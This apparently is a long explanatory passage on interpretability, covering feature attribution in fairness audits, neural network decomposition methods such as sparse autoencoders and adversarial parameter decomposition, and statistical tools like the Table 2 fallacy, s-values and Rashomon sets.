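An auditor who reads the weight learns that both models use the attribute, and that changing only the entry for group membership would change the estimate by 10 points. If the law forbids any use of the attribute, this is enough to reject both models. The auditor does not need to know where the data came from, and an activation pattern of zero would be a poor defence for the first firm.

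If the law instead requires equal treatment of equally able people, the weight alone doesn't show whether a model complies. Only the first model meets this requirement, but scores calculated from just the formula and the makeup of the two groups can't distinguish it from the second. For example, if half of the candidates belong to group B, the marginal version of SHAP gives each group B candidate −5 for group membership at both firms. The activation pattern does distinguish the models, because it is zero at the first firm and negative at the second.

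Deleting the attribute and retraining the model would give equally able people the same estimate at the second firm, but it would bring back the advantage from practice at the first. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the first firm's new model would multiply the score by 0.8 and give people in group B estimates 8 points higher than equally able people outside it. The image study by Wilming and colleagues describes a similar case in medicine, where a disease is equally common in both sexes but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them. A model that includes sex can correct for this difference and diagnose the disease more accurately.

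The activation pattern does not prove that the second firm's supervisors were prejudiced. If they had rated everyone fairly, but people in group B had performed worse because the firm gave them less training, the model would have the same weights and activation pattern. To find out which happened, the auditor would have to investigate how the firm trained and rated its employees.

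## Can a neural network be split into parts that each make sense?

A linear model is already divided into parts, with one weight for each feature, though people may disagree about what a weight means. A neural network can have billions of weights, and few of them mean anything alone. Anyone who wants to explain it part by part first has to decide what the parts are, and whether a different choice would have been just as good.

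The most obvious parts are the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons' outputs are the network's activations. A neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) call it unnecessarily long in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They add that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron in a language model might be active on legal phrases, Korean text and the names of fish.

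Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, which alternate layers of neurons with attention layers. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current position. A head can do several jobs or share one job with other heads, so heads are not reliable units either. Some researchers still see neurons as useful units, however. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by the research group Transluce, which argues that descriptions in terms of neurons are less wasteful than researchers had thought.

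### More features than neurons

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network in superposition represents more quantities than it has neurons, by giving each quantity its own combination of activations. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with a toy network that passes its inputs through a smaller number of internal units and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

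Suppose there are three inputs and two internal units, and b is zero. Input 1 sets the two units to (1, 0), input 2 sets them to (−0.5, 0.87), and input 3 sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows 120 degrees apart. If only input 1 is on, WᵀWx is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches the original input. If inputs 1 and 2 are both on, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both inputs come out at half their proper size.

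The network therefore works well as long as the inputs are rarely on together, just as most subjects rarely come up together in a text. But the first unit responds to all three inputs and the second responds to two, so only the three directions have meanings of their own, not the units. Researchers know these directions in the toy network, but have to find them in a trained language model.

### Learned features in the activations

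A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for such directions. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one point inside it. For each h, the autoencoder calculates how active each of its learned features is, usually with many more learned features than there are neurons. It then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of their directions:

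fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the vectors e and d and the constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most of the f's at zero. Many newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the largest f's. Finally, the researchers read the passages that most activate a learned feature and name it, such as "golf".

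A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the activations that enter a layer of neurons and predicts the ones that leave it, so it can replace the whole layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each learned feature also contributes to the outputs of later layers.

Both methods leave errors. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million learned features, trained on one layer of GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The replacement also has a different structure from the original layer, so it can learn a calculation that the network does not perform.

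Activations also don't show what a network does with them. A neuron can be very active on an image but have no influence on the classification, or count against it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore applied a sparse autoencoder to each neuron's estimated effect on the output. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the resulting patterns matched the image classes better than patterns in the activations did. The researchers then removed 2% of the channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter), chosen from the two patterns most closely related to "black widow". This greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and left accuracy for other classes largely unchanged.

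### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, and so runs into the question of uniqueness at once. Suppose a layer has two inputs and passes both on unchanged. One way to split its weights is into a part that copies x₁ and a part that copies x₂. Another split uses the average and the difference:

(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ + x₂)/2) + ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2)

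Both splits add up to the same layer. If only one input is non-zero at a time, the first split needs one part at a time and the second needs both. If the two inputs are always equal or exactly opposite, the second split needs only one. Preferring the split that uses fewer parts at a time therefore settles the choice, but the result depends on the data, so the same weights can divide differently if the network receives different inputs.

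Braun and colleagues built the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), around three aims. The parts should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple. For each input, the program uses gradients to estimate how much each part influences the output. It then runs the network with only the few most influential parts and adjusts them until the output matches that of the original network. A penalty discourages parts that spread over more layers or directions than necessary.

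APD recovered the known parts of three toy networks, including the one with superposition, but it would not have worked on a language model. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a thousand parts would have needed a thousand times the memory. Users also had to guess beforehand how many parts an input needs, and the gradient estimates APD relied on are often inaccurate.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) changed all three steps. Its method, SPD, breaks each weight matrix into rank-one parts. Each part measures the input along one direction and adds a multiple of another direction to the output. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a rank-one part takes 3,840 numbers to describe, while the full matrix takes 2.4 million. A small helper network predicts how important each part is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then reduces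 the unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. SPD also handled toy networks on which APD had struggled.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to transformers. It recovered the expected two steps in a toy model that had learned to repeat whatever followed an earlier marker. Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf, which left 96 active parts. Suppressing the part specific to "Woods" made "golf" much less likely but had little effect on the Bryant sentence, and the model could still name Woods when asked for a famous golfer. However, two sentences place few limits on the split. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a network, training can write new calculations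 into the unused parts instead of finding the existing ones.

### Adversarial ablation

In April 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire and their collaborators published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first of these methods to cover the layers of a complete language model. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

For an input x, part c adds (v_c·x)u_c to the layer's output. Researchers call v_c the direction the part reads and u_c the direction it writes. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition. The remainder Δ accounts for any difference between the sum of the parts and the layer's actual output.

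Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts with four aims. The parts must be faithful to the parameters, adding up to the original weights with a small Δ. They must be minimal, so that any one input needs few of them. They must be mechanistically faithful, so that removing any combination of unneeded parts leaves the output the same. Finally, they must be simple. Even a rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs, one when the input lies along its reading direction and one when it points the opposite way, so training also penalizes parts that are needed often.

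The third aim is much stricter than asking whether all the unneeded parts can be removed at once. Suppose that on some input, part A adds 3 to a word's score and part B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only A lowers the score by 3, so VPD counts both as important.

Without this rule, a decomposition could consist of invented parts, one for each sentence in the training data. Each part would produce the right output for its sentence, and all the others would count as unneeded. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the parts would form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. The rule prevents this because it requires the unneeded parts to be harmless in any combination, and the invented parts would interfere with each other.

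Nobody can test every combination, so VPD samples them. If the helper network gives a part the importance g, training multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r lies between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and a part with an importance of 0 can shrink to anything or disappear. SPD draws r at random. VPD does this too, but it also runs a search for the values of r that do the most damage to the output, and then adjusts the parts to limit that damage.

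A made-up example shows why random draws are not enough. Suppose 100 parts have an importance of 0, and 50 each add 0.1 to a score while the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Random values of r typically change the score by about 0.3, which may be small enough to pass the test. But removing only the 50 parts that subtract would raise it by 5.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and split the 24 weight matrices in its layers into parts. These matrices hold 28 million of the parameters. They did not split the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Training the decomposition began with 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each token.

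The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the parts alone, without the remainder Δ. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
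|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unneeded parts removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The percentages look worse than the losses because most of the training goes into the last small improvements. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The simplified model is still usable, but it leaves out a noticeable part of what the original learned.

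The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders that replaced the model's four layers of neurons. With the usual training, in which each transcoder learns only to imitate its own layer, VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. The comparison was partly unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 learned features active per layer, these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 under their training conditions, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

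But the performance of those transcoders depended heavily on which activations they received. When some that were trained on the original model's activations instead received activations altered by earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. With VPD, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, which makes them a poor guide to how the original layers work.

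The researchers used an intruder test to measure whether the parts make sense. A language model is given several passages on which a part is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the inactive one. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. VPD's parts did about as well as the learned features of ordinary transcoders, provided the test ignored importances below 0.1, and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

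Many parts are easy to name. One is active on the word "it", one on "and", "or" and "but", and another on the openings and titles of texts. The researchers could not work out what a few others respond to. Their automatic labels also sometimes missed simple patterns, such as a part being active just after the first token of a text.

The attention layers gave the clearest reason to prefer these parts to heads. In the second layer, several heads attend mostly to the previous token, and a single pair of parts accounts for this behaviour in all of them. When the researchers removed the interaction between the two parts, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had shown it strongly.

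### Editing one part by hand

If a part does one job, a researcher should be able to change that job without disturbing the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its writing direction with the one that makes "o" more likely, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with limited effects on other text.

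They compared the manual edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to train a small correction to the weights from examples. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, it did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, in which the model had a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, describes a similar experience with training. Its results improved once training changed only the one part whose label mentioned German.

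### What VPD leaves unexplained

The method is far from passing the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when they searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded parts for longer than in training. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations still severely disrupt the output. The researchers do not want complete robustness, because a long enough search can add up many tiny accidental effects, as with the 100 parts. But they have no rule for how much robustness is enough, and they think the method should be more robust than it is.

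They also have no general measure of how simple a part is. Their diagrams show how strongly one part affects the next on a given sentence, but nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram alone. That would require describing how the parts combine inside each neuron, where the response is not a simple sum.

The team wrote in *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the post announcing the paper, that the approach was more or less ready for models people care about. In the comments, one team member acknowledged that the approach would have trouble separating several processes in one layer if all were active on every token.

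### Larger models

An independent test casts doubt on that readiness. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to a single weight matrix of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. The parts VPD found scored 0.20 on the intruder test, no better than guessing, and were often active on the same tokens. The result may understate what VPD can do, because Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Bushnaq and colleagues say VPD needs careful tuning for each new model.

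The competing method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 0.62 on the same matrix. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and pairs each learned feature with one rank-one part, which is on exactly when the feature is active. The active parts are trained to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, whereas VPD's training relies on the model's final output, many layers later.

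Cao and colleagues used ASPD to trace a well-known process in GPT-2 small. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers did not specify what to look for, but ASPD found parts that detect the repeated name, "John", and pass this information to the attention heads that suppress that name.

ASPD drops some of VPD's requirements in return. Cao and colleagues left out the losses that make the parts add up to the weights and keep them harmless in combination, because those losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. The parts also depend on the learned features, so a second training run that produced different features would lead to a different division of the weights.

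| Method | Largest model covered here | What the researchers decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| APD | toy networks | all weights |
| SPD | GPT-2 small | the parts needed for two sentences |
| VPD, original work | 67 million parameters | all 24 matrices in the layers |
| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion parameters | one matrix |
| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 | activations at one layer |

Even Qwen-3-8B, with eight billion parameters, is small by current standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 6,000 times as many as VPD decomposed. A larger model probably also uses more parts on each token, and 205 is already more than a person can keep in mind, so the decomposition makes single parts easier to understand without making the model simulatable.

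### Training networks that are easier to split

Developers can train a network whose neurons and connections are easier to read, instead of dividing a finished one. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero throughout training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a given task did not need, which left a circuit, a small set of connected neurons and heads that can do the task.

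One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit contains a neuron that detects quotation marks of either kind and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

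For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits clearer but the predictions worse. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also reported early attempts to link a sparse network to an ordinary one, so that the sparse network could help explain the ordinary one. Cao and colleagues cite later work by Yan and colleagues (2026) that looks for sparse descriptions of existing networks' weights, but consider its interpretability limited.

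### Do the parts stay the same?

Training a sparse autoencoder or a decomposition starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If training only found parts that already existed in the network, different seeds should produce the same parts.

The random seed strongly affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared about 30% of their features. Autoencoders with a penalty on activity were more consistent across seeds than the newer kind that keeps only the largest values. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat the features as a useful way to divide the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

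Bushnaq and colleagues ran a similar check on their small model. They took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another run, and averaged the similarities. A value of 1 means the directions are identical.

| What they compared | Average similarity of the best matches |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, each imitating its own layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, imitating layers | 0.61 |
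| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole parts | 0.28 |

The figure for whole parts is low partly because it multiplies the other two. If two parts have a similarity of 0.7 in both directions, their similarity as a whole is 0.49. Before training, VPD's directions had a similarity of 0.13 and its whole parts 0.01, so the runs converge somewhat. But ordinary transcoders are much more consistent. The 0.81 is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result because they counted matching features instead of averaging similarities, and their autoencoders had about 32 times as many learned features.

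Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally good sets of parts rather than a single correct one. If they are right, that weakens their hope that the parts are the network's own mechanisms. If two runs explain the same weights with different parts, a reader who sees only one run can't tell which of its parts the other would also have found.

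When researchers allow an autoencoder more learned features, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved learned features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, while others were only finer versions of features it already had. A larger autoencoder's features can also be combinations of other features. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, a learned feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

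VPD seems to avoid splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, counting parts active at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders, the number of learned features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The researchers also report that 57% of the learned features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's parts. This second comparison is weaker than it looks because it counted a match only if the writing directions had a similarity above 0.5. VPD's best matches between seeds average just 0.48, so many parts may have had no match at all.

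### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Circuits can be just as hard to identify uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on logical tasks such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking for each input on without the other. They found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could fit the same activations. In these tests, the usual criteria therefore did not determine a unique explanation.

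A stricter test can rule out some circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts that the 67-million-parameter model needs to close the bracket in "< u , v >", which it predicts with a probability of 0.547. After they removed every part that seemed unneeded, the remaining 14 could still predict the bracket. But these 14 failed completely when an adversarial search could switch some of the removed parts back on. A circuit selected with adversarial search was much larger, and one for the same prediction two tokens earlier had 162 parts.

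The two ways of testing also led to opposite conclusions about whether a single step mattered. In the original model, removing certain outputs of the second layer's attention cut the probability of the bracket to 0.015. In the larger circuit, with every unneeded part switched off, the same removal left the probability close to 1. With adversarial testing, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result. The stricter, adversarial test was right here, but it does not guarantee a unique answer, as the differences between VPD's seeds show.

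### Learned features and shifting coefficients

Changing the number of features an autoencoder learns can change what each one means. Suppose a small autoencoder has one learned feature for dogs. A larger one might add a learned feature for poodles, and the dog feature might then stop responding to poodles. Its label would still be "dogs", but it would now mean dogs that no other learned feature covers. Similarly, the coefficient for vaccination in a linear model means something different once the model includes a feature for high risk.

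The cases differ in other respects. Adding the risk feature to the flu model produces a new model with different predictions, but two autoencoders with different seeds describe the same network. They are closer to the additive models whose curves change while their predictions stay the same, or to two codings of the same hospital data. A reader who knows both codings can convert one set of coefficients into the other exactly, but two sets of learned features generally can't be converted this way because each leaves out something different. There is also no equivalent for learned features of the algebra that predicts when a coefficient will reverse.

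A researcher with only the flu data cannot go back and vaccinate the same people differently, but someone with a copy of a neural network can remove a part, run the same text again and see exactly what changes. This shows what the part does inside the network, without any hidden confounder. The result still depends on which other parts are switched on at the time, but the researcher can vary those too.

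## What makes a feature-level explanation sturdier?

A researcher with only records of patients or borrowers can't remove a feature from the world and run it again, as one can with part of a neural network. But many reversals come from choices about which features to include, how many models to show, which signs to allow and what to write down. Developers can make these choices more carefully, although each improvement fixes only some of the problems.

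### Choosing features for one question

The two vaccination models disagree because they compare different people. A researcher who wants the effect of vaccination can decide which comparison to make before fitting a model, by drawing a causal diagram and using it to choose the features. Under the usual rule, the backdoor criterion, the features must block every open path that connects the exposure (the feature whose effect is in question) to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the exposure. In the flu example, the only such path is vaccination ← high risk → flu, so including risk status is enough. The criterion also excludes anything the exposure influences, such as antibodies.

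Researchers often know only part of the causal diagram. In *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025) recommend the modified disjunctive cause criterion for these cases. The researcher includes every earlier variable that influences the exposure, the outcome or both, along with proxies for unmeasured common causes, but excludes instrumental variables, which influence the outcome only through the exposure.

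A small example shows why adding an instrumental variable to a model can do harm. Suppose x has no effect on y, but x = z + u and y = u, where z and u are unrelated and have the same spread, and u is unmeasured. A model with only x gives it a coefficient of 0.5. Adding z raises the coefficient to 1, doubling the error, because holding z fixed removes the harmless variation in x and leaves only the variation that came from the confounder, u.

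Inoue and colleagues compared several ways of choosing features on the records of 1,461 Americans. They used two methods to estimate how much a low income in 1971 raised the risk of dying by 1992. One used a regression model of death, and the other weighted people so that the two income groups resembled each other. The table gives the added risk in percentage points.

| How they chose the features | Features | Regression | Weighting |
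|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor criterion | age, sex, race, education, physical activity | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Modified disjunctive cause criterion | the same, plus smoking, cholesterol and high blood pressure | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Common causes only | age, sex, race, physical activity | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Dropping features weakly related to death | age, sex, smoking, physical activity, cholesterol, high blood pressure | 6.9 | – |
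| Dropping features weakly related to income | age, sex, race, education, number of cigarettes, physical activity, cholesterol | – | 6.5 |

Inoue and colleagues concluded that the third and fourth choices had failed, because they left some backdoor paths open. A program that selects features by how well they predict death may drop education if the other features predict death almost as well without it, even when education also influences income.

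Their verdict depends on a diagram they assumed to be true. The data alone give little basis for preferring one choice over another, since the 95% interval for the estimate of 4.4 runs from 0.5 to 8.3 and includes every other figure in the table. Switching from regression to weighting changed the estimate about as much as dropping education did. None of the choices reversed the estimate's sign.

### The Table 2 fallacy

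A diagram drawn for one exposure justifies interpreting only that exposure's coefficient as its effect. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes the mistake of treating the model's other coefficients as effects of the same kind. The name comes from the layout of many medical papers, in which Table 1 describes the participants and Table 2 lists the adjusted estimates for every feature in a single model.

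One example is a model of stroke with three features, HIV infection, smoking and age. In the diagram for this example, age influences smoking and HIV infection, smoking influences HIV infection, and all three influence stroke. The coefficient for HIV is then its total effect on stroke. The coefficient for smoking leaves out the part of its effect that runs through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out the part that runs through smoking or HIV.

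The same thing happens in the invented flu population. The model with both features gives high risk a coefficient of 0.108. But 13.6% of high-risk people catch flu, compared with 4.5% of everyone else, a difference of 0.091. The coefficient is larger because it holds vaccination fixed, whereas high-risk people get vaccinated more often. Both figures are correct, but a health service planning hospital beds for high-risk people needs the smaller one.

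Other coefficients may not measure any effect. Suppose a family tendency that nobody recorded makes people more likely both to smoke and to have a stroke. The HIV coefficient is still right, because holding smoking fixed blocks the path from the tendency to HIV. But the smoking coefficient now includes the tendency's influence on stroke. If older people smoke more, the age coefficient is wrong too. A young smoker is then more likely than an old one to have the tendency, so comparing people who smoke equally creates a link between age and the tendency, even though the two are unrelated in the population.

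DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page, concludes that people can usually read at most one coefficient of a regression as a total effect, so anyone interested in several effects needs several models. In the stroke example, Westreich and Greenland would use all three features to estimate the effect of HIV, drop HIV to estimate the effect of smoking, and keep only age to estimate the effect of age. Their simpler suggestion is to list only the exposure in the table and the other features in a footnote. They also mention the objection that other researchers may need the direct effect of smoking to check HIV studies that did not record smoking. In that case, the text should identify it as a direct effect.

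*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the other coefficients are not worth reporting. Tables that include them are still common, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the problem with nearly three million Californian births.

This remedy gives up most of what Lipton's definition requires, because in a model built from a causal diagram only one coefficient has a reliable meaning, and the others are there to support it. Not having to read the supporting parts partly makes up for this. Westreich and Greenland think the wish for a tidy table discourages researchers from using flexible curves for features such as age, even where a curve would adjust for age better than a straight line.

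### Reporting how much the model matters

A researcher who is unsure of the diagram can report how much the coefficient depends on the choice of features. Leamer, whose theorem links t-values to sign changes, proposed the s-value (s for "sturdy") for this purpose. A t-value compares an estimate with the uncertainty from a limited sample, while an s-value compares it with the disagreement between models. With two features, a coefficient has two estimates, one with the other feature in the model and one without it. The s-value is the average of these estimates divided by half the distance between them. Its absolute value is greater than 1 exactly when both estimates have the same sign.

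For vaccination, the two estimates are 0.0106 and −0.0306. Their average is −0.0100 and half the distance between them is 0.0206, so

s = −0.0100 / 0.0206 = −0.49

In the model with risk status, the t-value is −5.4, far beyond the usual threshold of 2 in absolute value. The s-value is still below 1 in absolute value because the coefficient has the opposite sign in the other model. In Spanos's example, the feature whose coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.167 has an s-value of 0.5. The other feature's coefficient changes only from 0.7 to 0.833, and its s-value is 11.5.

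With more than two features, Leamer shrinks the coefficients towards zero by an uncertain amount instead of choosing whether to include each feature. The researcher states in advance how much of the outcome's variance the features might explain. The lower this figure, the more the coefficients shrink. Each range of figures gives a range of estimates, which is used to calculate the s-value as before.

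The documentation of sValues, a program that does these calculations, applies them to economic growth in 87 countries with 67 explanatory variables. When the expected share was between 10% and 50%, or between 10% and 100%, no coefficient had an s-value above 1 in absolute value. Some did when the share was between 50% and 100%, but only one, a measure of investment prices, also had a t-value above 2. According to the documentation, the signs of almost all the coefficients remain undetermined unless researchers have stronger reasons to prefer some variables over others.

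Such reasons can make the s-value irrelevant. Once doctors agree that risk status is a confounder, researchers can rule out the model that omits it for estimating the effect of vaccination, and that model's positive coefficient is no evidence against the negative coefficient in the model that includes it. A researcher can learn from the s-value of −0.49 that the choice of model matters, but not which model to choose.

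To draw a specification curve, the researcher lists every defensible combination of features, codings and methods, fits a model for each, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. Marks under each point show which choices produced it. The income study would give a curve of eight points, from 4.4 to 7.9. The marks would show that the three estimates from models without education, 6.3, 6.9 and 7.9, are all in the upper part of the curve, so a reader would know to ask whether education belongs in the model.

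Unlike in the vibration-of-effects studies, a researcher drawing the curve is supposed to leave out models that nobody would defend. This matters because readers are tempted to count the models on each side. Suppose a flu researcher has the risk indicator and ten features unrelated to vaccination, risk and flu. These eleven features allow 2,048 models. The vaccination coefficient is near −0.031 in the half that include the risk indicator and near +0.011 in the other half. A reader who counted models would conclude that the evidence is evenly divided, when the models disagree only because half of them omit a feature that everyone should include.

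Leamer asks in his slides whether an equation is less reliable if a researcher found it after 1,000 attempts and also published the other 999. The equation is the same either way. He concludes that transparency is not enough without accountability. A specification curve supports his point because it is only as good as the list of models it includes.

### Models that predict almost equally well

Another way to choose the models is by accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is close to the best:

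error(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(best model)

The developer chooses the tolerance ε, such as 0.05 to allow models up to 5% worse. Some versions set a fixed limit on the error instead.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying a feature's importance across the whole set of good models. They prefer the term "model reliance" because they measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the feature. One version is permutation importance, the increase in error when the feature's values are shuffled. The importance range runs from the lowest reliance in the set to the highest. If the range starts above zero, every good model uses the feature, but if it includes zero, at least one good model doesn't rely on it.

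An example with two identical features shows what the range adds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with a variance of 1, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂. Any weights that add up to 2 give the same predictions. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error by 2w₁², which is 0 if the model uses only x₂, 2 if it uses both equally and 8 if it uses only x₁. With weights between 0 and 2, each feature therefore has a range from 0 to 8. Shuffling both together raises the error by 8 in every model. A developer who saw only one model might call x₁ essential or useless, depending on the model. The ranges show that accurate predictions require at least one of the two features, and that either is enough.

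But the range does not show whether a feature is associated with the outcome. Every good model in the small suppressor example must subtract x₂, so the suppressor's range lies above zero. A researcher looking for associated features would still need something like an activation pattern.

A Rashomon set is difficult to list because it can be enormous. With ten features and trees four levels deep, it may contain more than a trillion trees (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, 2025). An earlier program, TreeFARMS, finds every tree within a tolerance but in no particular order. Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, lists the best trees first, so the developer can stop at any time. It uses a score, where lower is better, that for each tree is the sum of the scores of its two halves. If the two best left halves score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two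 best right halves score 0.10 and 0.32, the best trees score 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50. SORTD works out each new half only when it needs it, and it was up to a hundred times as fast as TreeFARMS. It accepts only yes-or-no features, so a developer first has to divide measurements such as age into bands.

Arslan and colleagues also tested how many trees a developer needs for a stable importance ranking. On 29 datasets, they compared the rankings from the best tree and from the best 100 trees with the ranking from the best 10,000. To compare the top five features, they divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one, so two lists that share four features score 0.67. For the full ranking, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.

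| Trees used | Datasets with a top-five overlap of at least 0.8 | Datasets with a τ of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree only | 19 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| Best 100 trees | 26 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The best tree alone is often a good guide to the leading features but a poor guide to the order of the rest. Even with 100 trees, the full ranking was still unsettled in 12 datasets.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) applies the idea to logistic regression models that may use only ten of 1,000 features. In one simulated dataset with strongly correlated features, the researchers saved the 1,000 best models. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, but the two had similar importance scores and seemed nearly interchangeable. A reader with only one model would have seen one of these features and not suspected the other.

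Zhang and colleagues think that whether someone needs several models depends on their purpose. A lender who wants predictable automatic decisions may do well with one model that has a unique set of parts, but someone who wants to learn about the data should not rely on a single feature set just because it has the smallest error.

All these ranges still depend on the assumption that the data include the important features. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this assumption. They used credit records of 10,459 people to predict who would repay a loan. The share of accounts with a balance seemed important when it was the only feature, but its range came to include zero as they added others. The External Risk Estimate, a score that banks buy from outside agencies, remained important in every near-optimal tree.

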